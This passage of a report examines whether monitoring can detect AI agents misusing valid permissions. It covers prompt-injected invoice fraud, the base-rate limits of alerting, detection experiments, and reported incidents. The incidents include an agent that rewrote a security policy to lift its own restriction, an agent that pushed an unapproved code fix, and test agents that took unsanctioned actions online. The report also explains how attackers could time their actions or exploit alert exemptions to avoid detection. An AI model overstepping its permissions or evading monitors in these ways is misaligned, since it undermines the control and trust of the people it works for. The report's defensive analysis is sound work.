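*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar fraud involving two agents. A user asks the first agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment, and the first agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment because it has no access to the email, just as the finance system had no access to the doctored invoice.

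According to the paper, an agent differs from older confused deputies in that it makes probabilistic decisions that depend on its prompt, and its authority may pass through several people and programs. These differences make the problem harder to fix in advance. Hardy's colleagues could have examined every place where the compiler's code wrote a file, though this would have been tedious. Reading an agent's code does not show in the same way what the agent will do.

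Identity records can reveal some confused deputies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition, in which **R** is the set of permitted pairs of principals and resources:

```
(user, resource) ∉ R     and     (agent, resource) ∈ R
```

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. If the agent uses a delegated token that identifies both the employee and the agent, a detector can look up their permissions and flag the mismatch.

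The invoice fraud does not meet this condition, because the user, Dana, and the agent are both allowed to edit supplier records. Only the thief lacks permission, and he does not appear in any identity record.

### Permitted steps with a prohibited result

The thief needed the agent to replace the bank details and pay the invoice, and both are part of its job. Muruaga gives a more general case: an agent may read confidential documents and may also send email outside the company. It can steal the documents by reading them and then emailing them out, without exceeding either permission. A token that lists both permissions cannot include a rule against combining them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) likewise criticises traditional access control for evaluating each action in isolation. The standard by Gazitt and colleagues lets a gateway send several requests in one message,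 but still defines them as independent of one another.

A monitor that remembers earlier actions can catch more misuse. Muruaga's system keeps a history of the session and a list of prohibited combinations of actions, and it refuses any action that would complete one. *AIRGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that records an agent's actions and intervenes more strongly when they match a known pattern, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network, or adding a hidden recipient to an email and then sending it. Neither email step looks alarming in a log by itself, but few legitimate tasks require both.

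Zhou and Zhang survey several such systems and say that these systems depend on the monitor observing the calls involved. If the accounts agent edits the supplier record in the finance software but pays through the bank's website, a monitor attached to only one of them will miss half the sequence.

The pattern also has to be rare in legitimate work. Every supplier that changes banks is later paid at the new account, so an alert on that sequence would fire for all of them. The time between the change and the payment is a better signal, because the hidden instruction was to pay at once and few suppliers change banks and receive money within the same minute. An attacker could avoid such an alert by leaving out that part of the instruction and waiting for the next invoice.

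### Rare misuse and false alerts

Even when proper and improper actions leave different records, misuse may be so rare that false alerts far outnumber real ones. In an invented example, a large company's agents perform 200,000 actions a day, of which two are misuse. Its detector seems impressive, with 99% recall (it finds 99% of the misuse) and a false-positive rate of 0.1% (it flags one harmless action in a thousand). It would still raise about 200 false alerts a day and about two real ones.

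On an average day it raises 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 true alerts and 199,998 × 0.001 ≈ 200 false ones. The chance that a given alert is real follows from Bayes' theorem, where *M* is misuse and *A* is an alert:

```
P(M | A) = P(M) × recall / [P(M) × recall + (1 − P(M)) × false-positive rate]
         = 0.00001 × 0.99 / [0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001]
         ≈ 0.0098
```

About one alert in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the false ones take 33 hours a day, more than four people's full-time work. Even perfect recall would add only 0.02 true alerts a day. These results depend almost entirely on the false-positive rate, as repeating the calculation with other values shows.

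| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.005% | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 2 | 50% |

A company that can review ten false alerts a day (its alert budget) would need a system that flags only 0.005% of harmless actions, or one in 20,000.

This argument is much older than AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that produced a million audit records a day and had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector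 could reach such a low rate and still catch most intrusions. He also believed that security staff would learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong, but he did not test this.

The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the detector evaluates each action separately and treats all actions as equally suspicious. If the 200,000 actions belong to 10,000 tasks and the detector evaluates whole tasks at the same 0.1% rate, it will raise ten false alerts a day instead of 200. The rate might be higher for whole tasks, since a long task gives the detector more chances to flag something unusual.

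A company can also concentrate its monitoring on the actions that do the most damage. If its agents change bank details 40 times a day and two of those changes are fraudulent, misuse accounts for one event in 20 rather than one in 100,000. Even a crude check that wrongly flags 5% of the honest changes would raise only about two false alerts a day. The low base rate makes it impractical to search every action for misuse, but it is a much weaker objection to watching a few dangerous actions closely.

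### Why behaviour baselines struggle with agents

A behaviour baseline must be built from a reasonably stable history, and some agents have almost none. Oswal and Cadeddu note that an agent may exist only for the duration of one task, whereas a conventional service runs for months and an employee stays for years. If each short-lived agent has its own identity, there is no history from which to build its baseline. Sharing one identity among them all provides plenty of history, but the baseline then mixes the behaviour of different agents. A reasonable compromise is to combine the histories of agents built from the same template, which works as long as they do similar jobs.

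Agents with long histories may still do varied work, and Oswal and Cadeddu expect them to attempt things that nobody anticipated. A general office assistant might search contracts on Monday and reorganise a shared drive on Tuesday. A baseline that flagged every new activity would flag much of the assistant's ordinary work, and a looser one would overlook misuse. The agent's normal behaviour might also change overnight when the company upgrades the model.

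The high volume of agents' activity causes further trouble. Paul Reid of AttackIQ, a security company, says in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that agents work with "overwhelming speed and force" compared with people. According to Oswal and Cadeddu, a person who is refused access reads the error message and stops, but an agent may keep trying. A burst of refusals, traditionally a sign of an attack, might therefore come from an agent that is merely stuck. Oswal and Cadeddu's own system keeps one row for each type of unrecognised action, however often an agent attempts it, so that a retry loop can't fill the table.

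If an AI agent uses an employee's login, the account's baseline of normal activity includes what both of them do. Suppose the employee never works at 3 a.m. but the agent does. After a few weeks, a payment at that hour looks normal for the account, and an intruder who stole the employee's password could then work at night without appearing unusual.

Security teams may weaken the baseline further by adding exceptions. Suppose the accounts agent sets off an alert for rapid edits every time it clears a backlog. After a month, an analyst might exempt its account from the rule, and the exemption would still apply on the day of the fraud. This is plausible, although nobody appears to have measured how often it happens with agents. Physical security has a similar weakness. Axelsson repeats advice from security circles that the time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when false alarms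 have made the staff lax.

These difficulties apply much less to an agent with a narrow job. The accounts agent does not change departments or log in while on holiday. If it reads invoices, looks up suppliers and pays them every day for six months, it may be much more regular than the clerk it replaced. The practitioners in IT Brew's article rely on this idea. Brian Golumbeck of Optiv, a security firm, argues that an agent should have a defined scope, and that a company should stop it or ask someone for a decision when it tries to go further. Jon Baker of AttackIQ recommends looking for access to unusual resources and operations that make no sense for the agent's role, and checking what happened before and after. Both work for companies that sell security services, and the article contains no measurements of how regular agents are. Baker also concedes that an attacker acting through an agent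 might not behave very differently from a company's own agent pushing against its limits.

An agent's regular behaviour helps detection only if the baseline tracks the right thing. Suppose the accounts agent makes 40 payments a day on average, with a standard deviation of five. One fraudulent payment raises the day's count by a fifth of a standard deviation, too little to trigger an alert at any sensible threshold. If the baseline also included changes of bank details, there might be only three in six months, so the thief's change, the fourth, would look unusual.

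### How much of the claim survives

Misuse often requires a step that ordinary work does not. A thief has to send the money to an account he controls, and someone stealing documents has to send them somewhere he can read them. Few attacks are likely to be undetectable, because the whole sequence of actions would have to match honest work in everything the company could record, including the recipient and the text that prompted them.

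Tran-Truong and colleagues report a proof that a permission monitor without access to the content or quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. Suppose the accounts agent also answers suppliers' questions by email. A supplier could trick it into including a competitor's prices in its reply. The agent, the recipient and the time of day would all be normal, and the email might be no longer than usual, so only its content would be wrong. Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that companies need to combine permissions with checks on content.

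Such an email would not appear in an identity log, but anyone who read the email could see the problem. Misuse of a valid permission is hard to see in identity logs alone, but calling it "undetectable" is too strong.

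## What controlled experiments show about detection

A company has to know which programs are agents before it can watch them for misuse. Employees often install agents without telling anyone, and a home-made agent may be a short script with no product name. If the last section's argument about behavioural twins is right, a detector will confuse such an agent with an ordinary script unless it checks which service each one contacts.

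### Telling agents from ordinary scripts

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for agents on Windows laptops. It tries to identify the online service behind each connection and checks whether the connected program has started a shell, which runs commands on the computer. If a program is connected to a known language-model service and is also running commands, Agent Detector reports it as a probable agent.

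The test ran five times on one workstation, each time with the same 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that are not agents by themselves, and nine harmless workloads. The synthetic agents didn't use a language model. Most were scripts that contacted a real model provider every few seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell. This reproduces an agent's outward signs, which are all the detectors check. Three of the harmless workloads used the same scripts but contacted an ordinary service, such as a library of software packages, instead of a model provider. Most of the others were routine developer tasks, such as installing a package or copying a code repository.

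For comparison, Canale and Soulis ran two rules that used behaviour alone. The narrow rule flagged an interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as Python) if it had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The broad rule flagged any program that met both conditions. They also tried a list of known agents' file names. The table counts a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs.

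| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| List of known file names | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation. On the workstation's own software, the broad rule flagged a real coding agent, but it also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop program because both start shells and hold web connections.

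Agent Detector's perfect score is limited evidence of its reliability, because Canale and Soulis changed two of its rules after it failed on these same tests. An early version flagged one of the harmless workloads, and the next missed four agents. The final results on those five cases show that the changes worked, but not how well the detector would do on unfamiliar programs. It also found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. When the researchers repeated the tests with administrator rights, it found 11. With so few agents, even finding all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate of 74%.

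The result for the twins is more reliable because it follows from how the rules work and does not depend on the sample size. However, the exact share of false alarms means little because it depends on how many twins the researchers chose to include.

Agent Detector's main weakness is timing. In normal use it takes a snapshot once an hour, so it can miss an agent that is briefly idle. Canale and Soulis scanned one agent 40 times at random moments. The agent called a model provider every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. The detector found it in 15 scans, or 38%. The agent had an open connection in only 18 of the scans, so most of the misses happened because the connection was closed at the time.

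Agent Detector can also miss agents that stay connected for more than a few minutes. Many model providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so an address alone doesn't identify the service. For these providers, the detector checks the DNS cache, Windows' temporary record of recent name lookups. Entries expire within minutes, and an agent that keeps its connection open doesn't need to look the name up again. In a test with four providers, repeated three times, all 12 agents stayed connected for six minutes, but the detector could not identify any of their connections after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Providers that publish their own address ranges, such as Anthropic, don't have this problem.

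The detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. The behavioural rules caught the last one, but they would also have flagged its harmless counterpart.

None of this tests whether a detector can find misuse. Agent Detector does not read prompts or files, and a company can list the tools it has approved, which would include the accounts agent. If that agent ran on a laptop, a scan would return the same result for it before and after it read the doctored invoice.

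### When the log names the wrong party

Checking identity distinguishes two otherwise identical agents only if the recorded identity is correct. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, found that an audit log can attribute one agent's actions to another. Their log identified each caller by the credential it presented, which sometimes named the wrong party. In one case, the log attributed a data leak to an agent that had behaved properly, when another agent was responsible. The researchers found such errors by checking when the calls took place.

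Baig and colleagues think this is true of most production audit logs. That seems likely, since a borrowed login causes much the same error. The experiment shows that the error can happen, but doesn't measure how often it happens at ordinary companies. In the accounts example, an analyst might suspend an uninvolved reporting program while the accounts agent continued to pay the thief. A behaviour baseline would also draw on the wrong account's history.

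Agent Detector has a related weakness. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice and records the employee's acceptance in the Windows event log. But Canale and Soulis point out that any program running under the employee's account could write the same entry. The record therefore shows only that something with the employee's identity, which might have been an agent, accepted the notice.

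Even a correct attribution may not be what an investigator needs. Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run their tests, and at first their detector attributed one of the test programs to that agent. The attribution was correct, because the agent had started the program, but it was no use for the experiment. They changed how the test programs were launched, to remove the connection.

### Finding attacks within ten false alerts a day

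*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a task closer to a SOC's daily work. It simulated a large technology company, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. In the default version, 200 employees used 343 devices, and 23 services ran on 166 machines. Together they produced 415,040 events a day in 35 kinds of log.

Canale added 26 types of attack to this activity. Some involved people, such as an employee using emergency access when there was no emergency. Others involved non-human identities (services, machines and automated jobs), such as a service reading 10 to 30 times its usual volume of data or calling a function it had never called before. The simulation also included legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

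The simulated principals are people and conventional programs, not AI agents. Several attacks still resemble agent misuse, because they involve a legitimate service doing something it can do but normally does not.

Canale compared detection methods by their recall within a budget of ten false positives a day. This meant ranking each method's alerts from most to least suspicious and counting the attacks found before the false alerts exceeded ten a day. The results are averages over ten simulated 36-hour periods, with the first 12 hours of each used for learning.

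| Method | False positives a day at its own setting | Recall at its own setting | Recall within ten false positives a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Correlation rules | 4,310 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Tuned correlation rules | 62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Graph fusion | 688 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Tuned graph fusion | 19 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Signatures match single events against fixed patterns. Correlation rules also check records such as the on-call schedule and count events over time. Behaviour baselines cover each person, device and service, and flag activity that is new or unusual in volume. Graph fusion combines signals from rules and baselines across connected identities.

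Signatures found 73% of the attacks, more than tuned graph fusion did, but they also raised thousands of false alerts. Behaviour baselines found more than half of the attacks at their own setting but only 7% within the budget. This is a poor result for the method vendors sell as UEBA, although Canale tested baselines written for the study, not a commercial product.

In this simulation, tuning raised the rules' recall within the budget from zero to 0.52. During the warm-up, tuning identified which accounts set off which rules through harmless activity, and the rules stopped alerting on those combinations. Such exemptions could hide an agent's misuse, as the last section described, but a SOC that granted none might never reach the alerts that matter.

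The scores at ten false positives a day depend on choosing the best cut-off with knowledge of which alerts are real. Canale therefore repeated the comparison with cut-offs fixed in advance. The recall of the tuned fusion methods stayed within one percentage point of its earlier level, but each method produced more than ten false positives a day in two to four of the seven test periods.

#### How fusion combines weak signals

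Fusion gives each principal or device a risk score, *r*, and raises it whenever a detector produces a signal of weight *w*:

```
new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)
```

Two signals of 0.5 combine to give a risk of 0.75. The risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens.

The more successful versions also reduce the weight of signals that occur often. If a detector gives a signal the score *s* and its rule fires *f* times a day, then:

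```
w = s / (1 + f/10)
```

A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of about 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but 0.08 if the rule fires 90 times a day. With the second formula, fusion found 49% of the attacks within the budget before any tuning of the rules, compared with 10% without it. Simply adding the signals together found 2%. Behaviour baselines did badly as a source of separate alerts, but fusion could still use the same kind of evidence.

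Graph fusion also shares risk between connected identities, such as an employee, the employee's laptop and a job the employee started. Each signal adds 40% of its weight to its neighbours. In a hypothetical example, an unusual login produces a signal of 0.65 on an employee's account, and an unusual command produces another of 0.65 on a service the employee controls. Neither signal alone reaches the alert threshold of 0.7. Adding 40% of the service's signal, or 0.26, to the account raises the account's risk to 1 − (0.35 × 0.74) = 0.74, which is above the threshold.

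Canale measured the value of these links by turning off the sharing of risk while keeping the attacks and signals the same. The simulation divides its logs into layers, such as employees' devices, administrative work and running software. For the 121 attack cases with evidence in more than one layer, recall within the budget was 0.81 with the links and 0.62 without them. The links made little difference for the 238 cases with evidence in a single layer, where recall was 0.66 with them and 0.63 without.

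This is good evidence for connecting an agent's records across systems. Canale's emergency-access attack, for example, leaves traces in the emergency request, the login session, the privileged commands and the software those commands affect, each of which may be inconclusive on its own. But graph fusion can only combine signals that already exist. If the change of bank details produces no signal in the finance system and the invoice produces none in the email system, linking their records won't reveal the attack.

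The links also made more work for analysts, who opened 4.3 case files for each attack found by the recommended graph-based system, against 2.2 with fusion that did not use links. Hubs with many links spread suspicion too widely, so Canale's method does not pass risk through anything with more than 150 neighbours. An account that a company shares among many agents might become such a hub, although the study did not test this. When identity records lacked the inventory that connects laptops to their owners, fusion raised 64% more false positives.

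#### What the methods missed

Attacks through non-human identities were the hardest to find. The best method for this group, at its own setting, found 58% of them, compared with 81% for the best method on people and 90% for the best on running code. These figures don't account for the ten-a-day budget, so a working SOC would probably find fewer.

In 39 simulated attacks, a service read a whole database table or sent an unusual amount of data to another site. Each theft appeared in only one log, and every method missed these thefts within its alert budget. Canale then added a baseline for how much each principal normally reads from each table at each hour of the day, and a similar one for transfers between sites. With these baselines, the recommended system found 29 of the 39 thefts with no additional false positives. Canale designed the baselines after seeing the failure, so 29 out of 39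 is an optimistic estimate for new cases.

This is probably the simulated attack most relevant to agents, because a service that is allowed to read a table but reads far too much of it resembles a manipulated agent copying a customer database. The successful baseline measured the right quantity and accounted for the nightly backups. A baseline that ignored the time of day raised alerts on those backups and missed 12 of 14 unusual transfers.

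Novelty was a less dependable signal. In one test, the simulated company installed new software every day, so "first seen" soon stopped being a useful warning. With 300 harmless new programs a day, fusion's recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 0.70 to 0.05. A general-purpose agent's varied work could have a similar effect, though the simulation included no such agent.

Attacks were also harder to find in a larger company. When Canale multiplied people and traffic by ten, the recall of one fusion method within the same budget fell from 0.62 to 0.32. The computation needed per event stayed flat, but analysts had to find each attack among far more noise.

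### Language models, new attacks and real logs

A language model can reduce that noise by reviewing alerts before an analyst does. In a separate set of simulations, Canale let models close alerts they considered harmless. The models removed about 90% of the false positives from the analysts' queue, but depending on the setup, they also removed between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that fusion had found.

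A stricter arrangement worked better. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts, and the model could close the others only when it stated high confidence. Over three simulated periods, the complete system found 61% of the attacks at 5.8 false positives a day, and the model hid none of the attacks that the earlier stages had found. Over three new periods, the system found 57% of the attacks, and the model hid four that the earlier stages had found.

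The system performed much worse on unfamiliar attacks than these averages suggest. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types only after finalising the rules. The complete system found 113 of 128 cases of the older types (88%) but only 14 of 81 cases of the newer ones (17%). Recall also fell for the individual methods, from 0.85 to 0.22 for tuned rules and from 0.97 to 0.30 for tuned graph fusion. Agent misuse may well be a new attack type for a SOC whose rules predate its agents, so the lower figures are a better guide than the averages.

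The results were even worse on real records. Los Alamos National Laboratory has published 58 days of login records containing 1.05 billion events, including the activity of a red team (specialists hired to imitate attackers). The novelty signals from Canale's baselines fired 32,000 times a day on this data, because employees constantly log in to machines they have not used before. Even when allowed 100 false positives a day, Canale's systems found the red team only once, in an alert that contained evidence of 19 of the 169 labelled cases.

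The comparison puts graph fusion at a disadvantage, because it had only one kind of log and no tables connecting people to their devices. Many companies' logs presumably fall between this and the simulation, in which every system keeps complete records. In another real dataset, a US defence research programme's record of activity on one computer, graph fusion found all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false positives a day. No method found any of the attacks when limited to ten false positives a day. Canale did not run detectors built for that kind of data, so better results may be possible.

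Attacks are also unrealistically frequent in the simulation. It has about 35 attack cases a day among 200 employees, so an analyst who opens an alert has a good chance of finding a real attack. In an ordinary company, a detector with the same recall might raise ten false alerts a day when there is only one real case in several months, so the base-rate problem would return.

### The same permission in different circumstances

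In *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments*, Elsharkawy (2026) studied changes to IAM policies, the documents that set out what an account may do, in Amazon's cloud. Security analysts review these changes, and Elsharkawy asked whether a model could rank them better if it knew what else had happened around them. The comparison is much like the one between the honest and fraudulent changes of bank details.

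The experiment used 534 observations from a test account in Amazon's cloud. They included 207 usable pairs, each with one normal and one suspicious case that had the same policy and surrounding systems but different recorded behaviour. The first of three models used only the policy. The second also used the environment, such as which secrets and administrator roles the account contained. The third added behaviour from CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log.

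In one pair, somebody grants an account full administrator access. The normal version comes from an established role that uses Amazon's usual web console and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). The suspicious version comes from an unfamiliar program without that second proof, after failed attempts to explore the account's permissions. The third model adds up the contributions of the different kinds of evidence:

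| Contribution to priority score | Normal case | Suspicious case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting value | 20.30 | 20.30 |
| Policy | −2.78 | −2.78 |
| Environment | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Behaviour | −0.71 | +7.08 |
| Total | 16.32 | 24.11 |

The policy-only model gave both cases in each pair the same score, as expected from the twin argument. The model with behavioural evidence scored the suspicious case higher in 200 of the 207 pairs (96.6%).

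The full model also ranked cases better near the top of a simulated review queue. Of its first 25 cases, 24 were high-priority, compared with 20 for the policy-only model. Among the first 50, however, the model that used policy and environment but not behaviour did best, finding all 30 high-priority cases in the test, while the full model found 28.

The 96.6% figure is weaker evidence than it appears because a formula, rather than an analyst, decided which cases deserved priority. The formula took account of unfamiliar authentication and the timing of activity, so a model that receives related information has an advantage in reproducing the scores. The study shows that behavioural records can separate cases that look identical in a policy, but not that a real analyst would agree with the ranking or that the model would work in another company's account.

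The result is also hard to apply to agents. Missing multi-factor authentication, unfamiliar software and failed exploration are signs of an intruder, but the manipulated accounts agent would sign in as it did every morning, use its usual software and get no errors. Elsharkawy reports that the model tended to score suspicious cases too low when their recorded behaviour resembled normal activity, as this agent's would. The model also raised false alarms when legitimate administrators used unfamiliar command-line tools, so a newly installed agent might look suspicious while doing legitimate work.

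The test used 12 patterns of behaviour, five normal and seven hostile, and did not examine whether the model could recognise a new one. CloudTrail entries can also arrive 5 to 15 minutes after an event, so even a correct score might appear after an agent had changed the bank details and sent the payment.

### The missing test on agent misuse

A direct test would let a working AI agent misuse a valid permission, send the resulting identity records to a commercial monitoring product and check whether it raises an alert. None of these experiments did this, and a short search found no published test that did. One may exist, but without it the central claim about missed alerts has no direct measurement behind it. Vendors' claims that a behaviour baseline will detect when an agent departs from its job are weaker for the same reason.

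*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that examines execution traces, the records of the steps an agent takes as it works. Its benchmark contains thousands of normal and abnormal behaviours in healthcare and corporate procurement, and the paper reports that the detector outperformed general-purpose AI models at finding the abnormal ones. The procurement cases are similar to the accounts example, but an execution trace can show how an agent reached a decision, which the finance system's log does not. The result is a reason to collect traces, but it gives little idea of how a SIEM would perform without them.

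*LogJack* (2026) found that content filters from the three largest cloud providers failed to recognise malicious instructions in log text before an agent read it. However, these filters inspect what goes into a model and do not monitor what an account does afterwards.

Professional testers are still working out how to evaluate security products for agents. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO, 2026) had only a proposed draft of its guidelines in June. The draft covers products ranging from gateways that control an agent's requests to protections built into the agent itself. Independent test results will be hard to compare until testers agree on what these products should do and how to score them.

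A useful test could combine parts of the existing experiments. Researchers could give the accounts agent two requests to change a supplier's bank details, one that Dana had approved and one from a doctored invoice, while keeping the account, permission and software the same. They could mix many such pairs into months of ordinary work and count how many bad changes each product caught within a fixed number of alerts. They should withhold some attack types from the people who tune the product, because recall fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks in Canale's simulation.

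Repeating the test with a borrowed login, a shared account, delegated access and a separate agent identity would show whether better identity records lead to more alerts on misuse or only make alerts easier to trace.

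## What reported incidents show about who noticed, and when

Without a direct test of whether monitoring products detect an agent's misuse, the next best evidence comes from reported incidents. A full account of an incident would include whose identity the agent used, whether the access system permitted the action, whether an alert fired, who noticed, from what signal, and how much later. Public accounts seldom include all of these details, and some of the best-known stories are thinly sourced or were staged.

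### An agent that changed a security policy

In a keynote at the RSAC security conference in March 2026, George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described a case much like the accounts example. According to VentureBeat (2026), a chief executive's AI agent at a Fortune 50 company (one of the 50 largest in the United States by revenue) was trying to fix a problem but lacked a permission it needed, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Nobody had compromised the agent, every identity check passed, and the company found the change by accident.

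The agent lacked permission to make the repair but passed every check, probably because it had permission to edit the policy that blocked it. The accounts agent would be in the same position if it could edit the setting that holds its $10,000 payment limit. Given an invoice for $12,000, it could raise the limit and then pay, and the system would allow both steps.

"By accident" implies that no alert led the company to the change, but one may have fired and gone unread. It is unclear from the press accounts what the accident was, how long the altered policy had been in force or what monitoring the company had. VentureBeat claims that every identity product launched at the conference missed the incident, but vendors had only just launched them, and nothing in the article suggests that the company was using one.

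It is also unclear whose identity the agent used. If the agent used the chief executive's own login, an analyst might hesitate to question the change. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that under most default logging settings, an agent's activity looks the same as a person's.

Kurtz's second story took place at another Fortune 50 company, where about 100 agents worked together in Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent found a software defect and posted about it. Another, Agent 12, added a fix to the company's code, though no person had approved the handover. The team found out afterwards. VentureBeat mentions no damage, and the fix may have been a good one.

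SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026), by a second reporter at the conference, gives a different account of these incidents. It says that a company gave an agent its security policy and the agent rewrote the policy to get around the guardrails. It also says that an agent in a Slack channel "managed to get around every security boundary". If so, the Slack case would be closer to intrusion than to misuse.

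Kurtz named neither company, and the press accounts include no logs or second witness. The conference programme, RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), advertised the talk as revealing "three critical failures happening now". Kurtz also had a commercial interest, as CrowdStrike (2026) had announced new products for discovering and monitoring AI agents the day before the talk. The stories may still be true, since an agent with permission to edit its own restrictions could plausibly do what he described. But the stories are poor evidence of how often this happens or what a well-run SOC would miss.

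### An invoice email that was a test

On 8 May 2026 an AI agent sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" from an employee's mailbox to an outside company's finance chief. Graeber, writing for the security company Red Canary, traces the email through Microsoft's logs in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. The case closely resembles the accounts example, but it was not a real attack.

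Several details show that Graeber staged it. He calls it a scenario, and Red Canary's introduction to the series lists it as one of three. The mailbox is his own, at "ContosoCorp", a variant of the name Microsoft gives to fictional customers in its documentation. The template behind the agent is labelled "NOT FOR PROD" (not for live use), and the recipient's address begins with "bigwig_CFO".

The test still shows what such an email looks like in the records. Graeber had given the agent permission to send mail on his behalf about 20 minutes earlier. The email went out, and Microsoft's sign-in log listed the agent's login with a risk level of "none". Graeber starts by assuming that the email is suspicious and doesn't describe an alert or a person who spotted it. His post is therefore about investigating misuse after somebody has noticed it.

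Even establishing that took three logs. The mailbox log listed both the agent and the user, but the network address it recorded belonged to Microsoft. The log of calls to Microsoft's services contained the true address. The sign-in log contained the agent's readable name and enough detail for Graeber to infer that the agent was acting for the user, which Microsoft doesn't state outright. None of the logs includes the instruction that led to the email. There may not have been one, because the request came from PowerShell, a command-line tool, and the post doesn't show a language model deciding anything.

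Aviatrix, another security vendor, later presented the exercise as a "security incident" from May 2026, with the same mailbox and subject line. Anyone compiling statistics from such pages would count a demonstration as an attack.

### Advice that an employee followed

The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes a March 2026 incident in which an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent's only action was to post an answer in the company forum, which it did without authorisation. Another employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours employees could access sensitive company and user data they had no right to see.

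Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data and that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, adds that the advice was inaccurate.

This incident shows a gap that better agent identities would not close. An employee set off the exposure by following the agent's advice in good faith, using a valid permission. The access logs of the affected systems therefore presumably name the employee. The agent would appear only in the forum's records, so an analyst who searched the access logs for agents would not find it.

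The exposure ended within two hours, which suggests that somebody noticed quickly, but neither account reports who noticed or whether an alert helped. If data suddenly became available to many employees, a conventional rule about changes to access might well have caught it. Such a rule would not catch a wrong payment, because the payment would not change anyone's access.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in a test

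Tests can catch behaviour that a company might never notice, because testers are looking for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that in ten of those runs (about 8%), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to contribute malicious code to a public open-source project. Another began a campaign to persuade a project's maintainer to approve something.

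The agents did this without escaping their test environment. Bhushan, who designs identity systems for companies, explains that they could do more than they were meant to have the authority to do. He contrasts this "authority failure" with "containment failure", in which an agent defeats the controls meant to hold it. Authority failure corresponds closely to what this report calls misuse, and containment failure to intrusion.

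The code contribution needed no special access, because anyone may propose a change to most public software projects. A maintainer would have to read the code to see that it was malicious.

The 8% figure doesn't transfer to an accounts department, because AISI gave the agents a hacking challenge, which makes hostile actions far more likely than processing invoices would. The figure also combines several models that may have behaved very differently. Bhushan is reporting second-hand and doesn't say how AISI found the actions or whether anyone outside the test noticed them.

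### Tokens stolen from Salesloft

The best-documented case is the theft of OAuth tokens held by Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites. Many customers had given Drift these credentials to connect it to Salesforce, a service that stores their sales and support records. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how an intruder used the stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from those Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

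Drift's language model had no part in the theft, which needed only the tokens.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder has access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code |
| 8 August | Earliest known use of stolen tokens to take data from Salesforce |
| 9 August | The intruder uses other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
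| 18 August | The theft from Salesforce continues until at least this date |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens, and Salesloft tells customers of "a security issue" |
| 26 August | Google publishes a warning about the theft |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the theft also involved email tokens |

The thief had 12 days between the first known use of a token and its revocation. SecurityWeek (2025) reported in September that Mandiant, Google's investigation business, had traced the attack back to Salesloft's GitHub account. That earlier intrusion took six months to detect, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft’s GitHub in March*.

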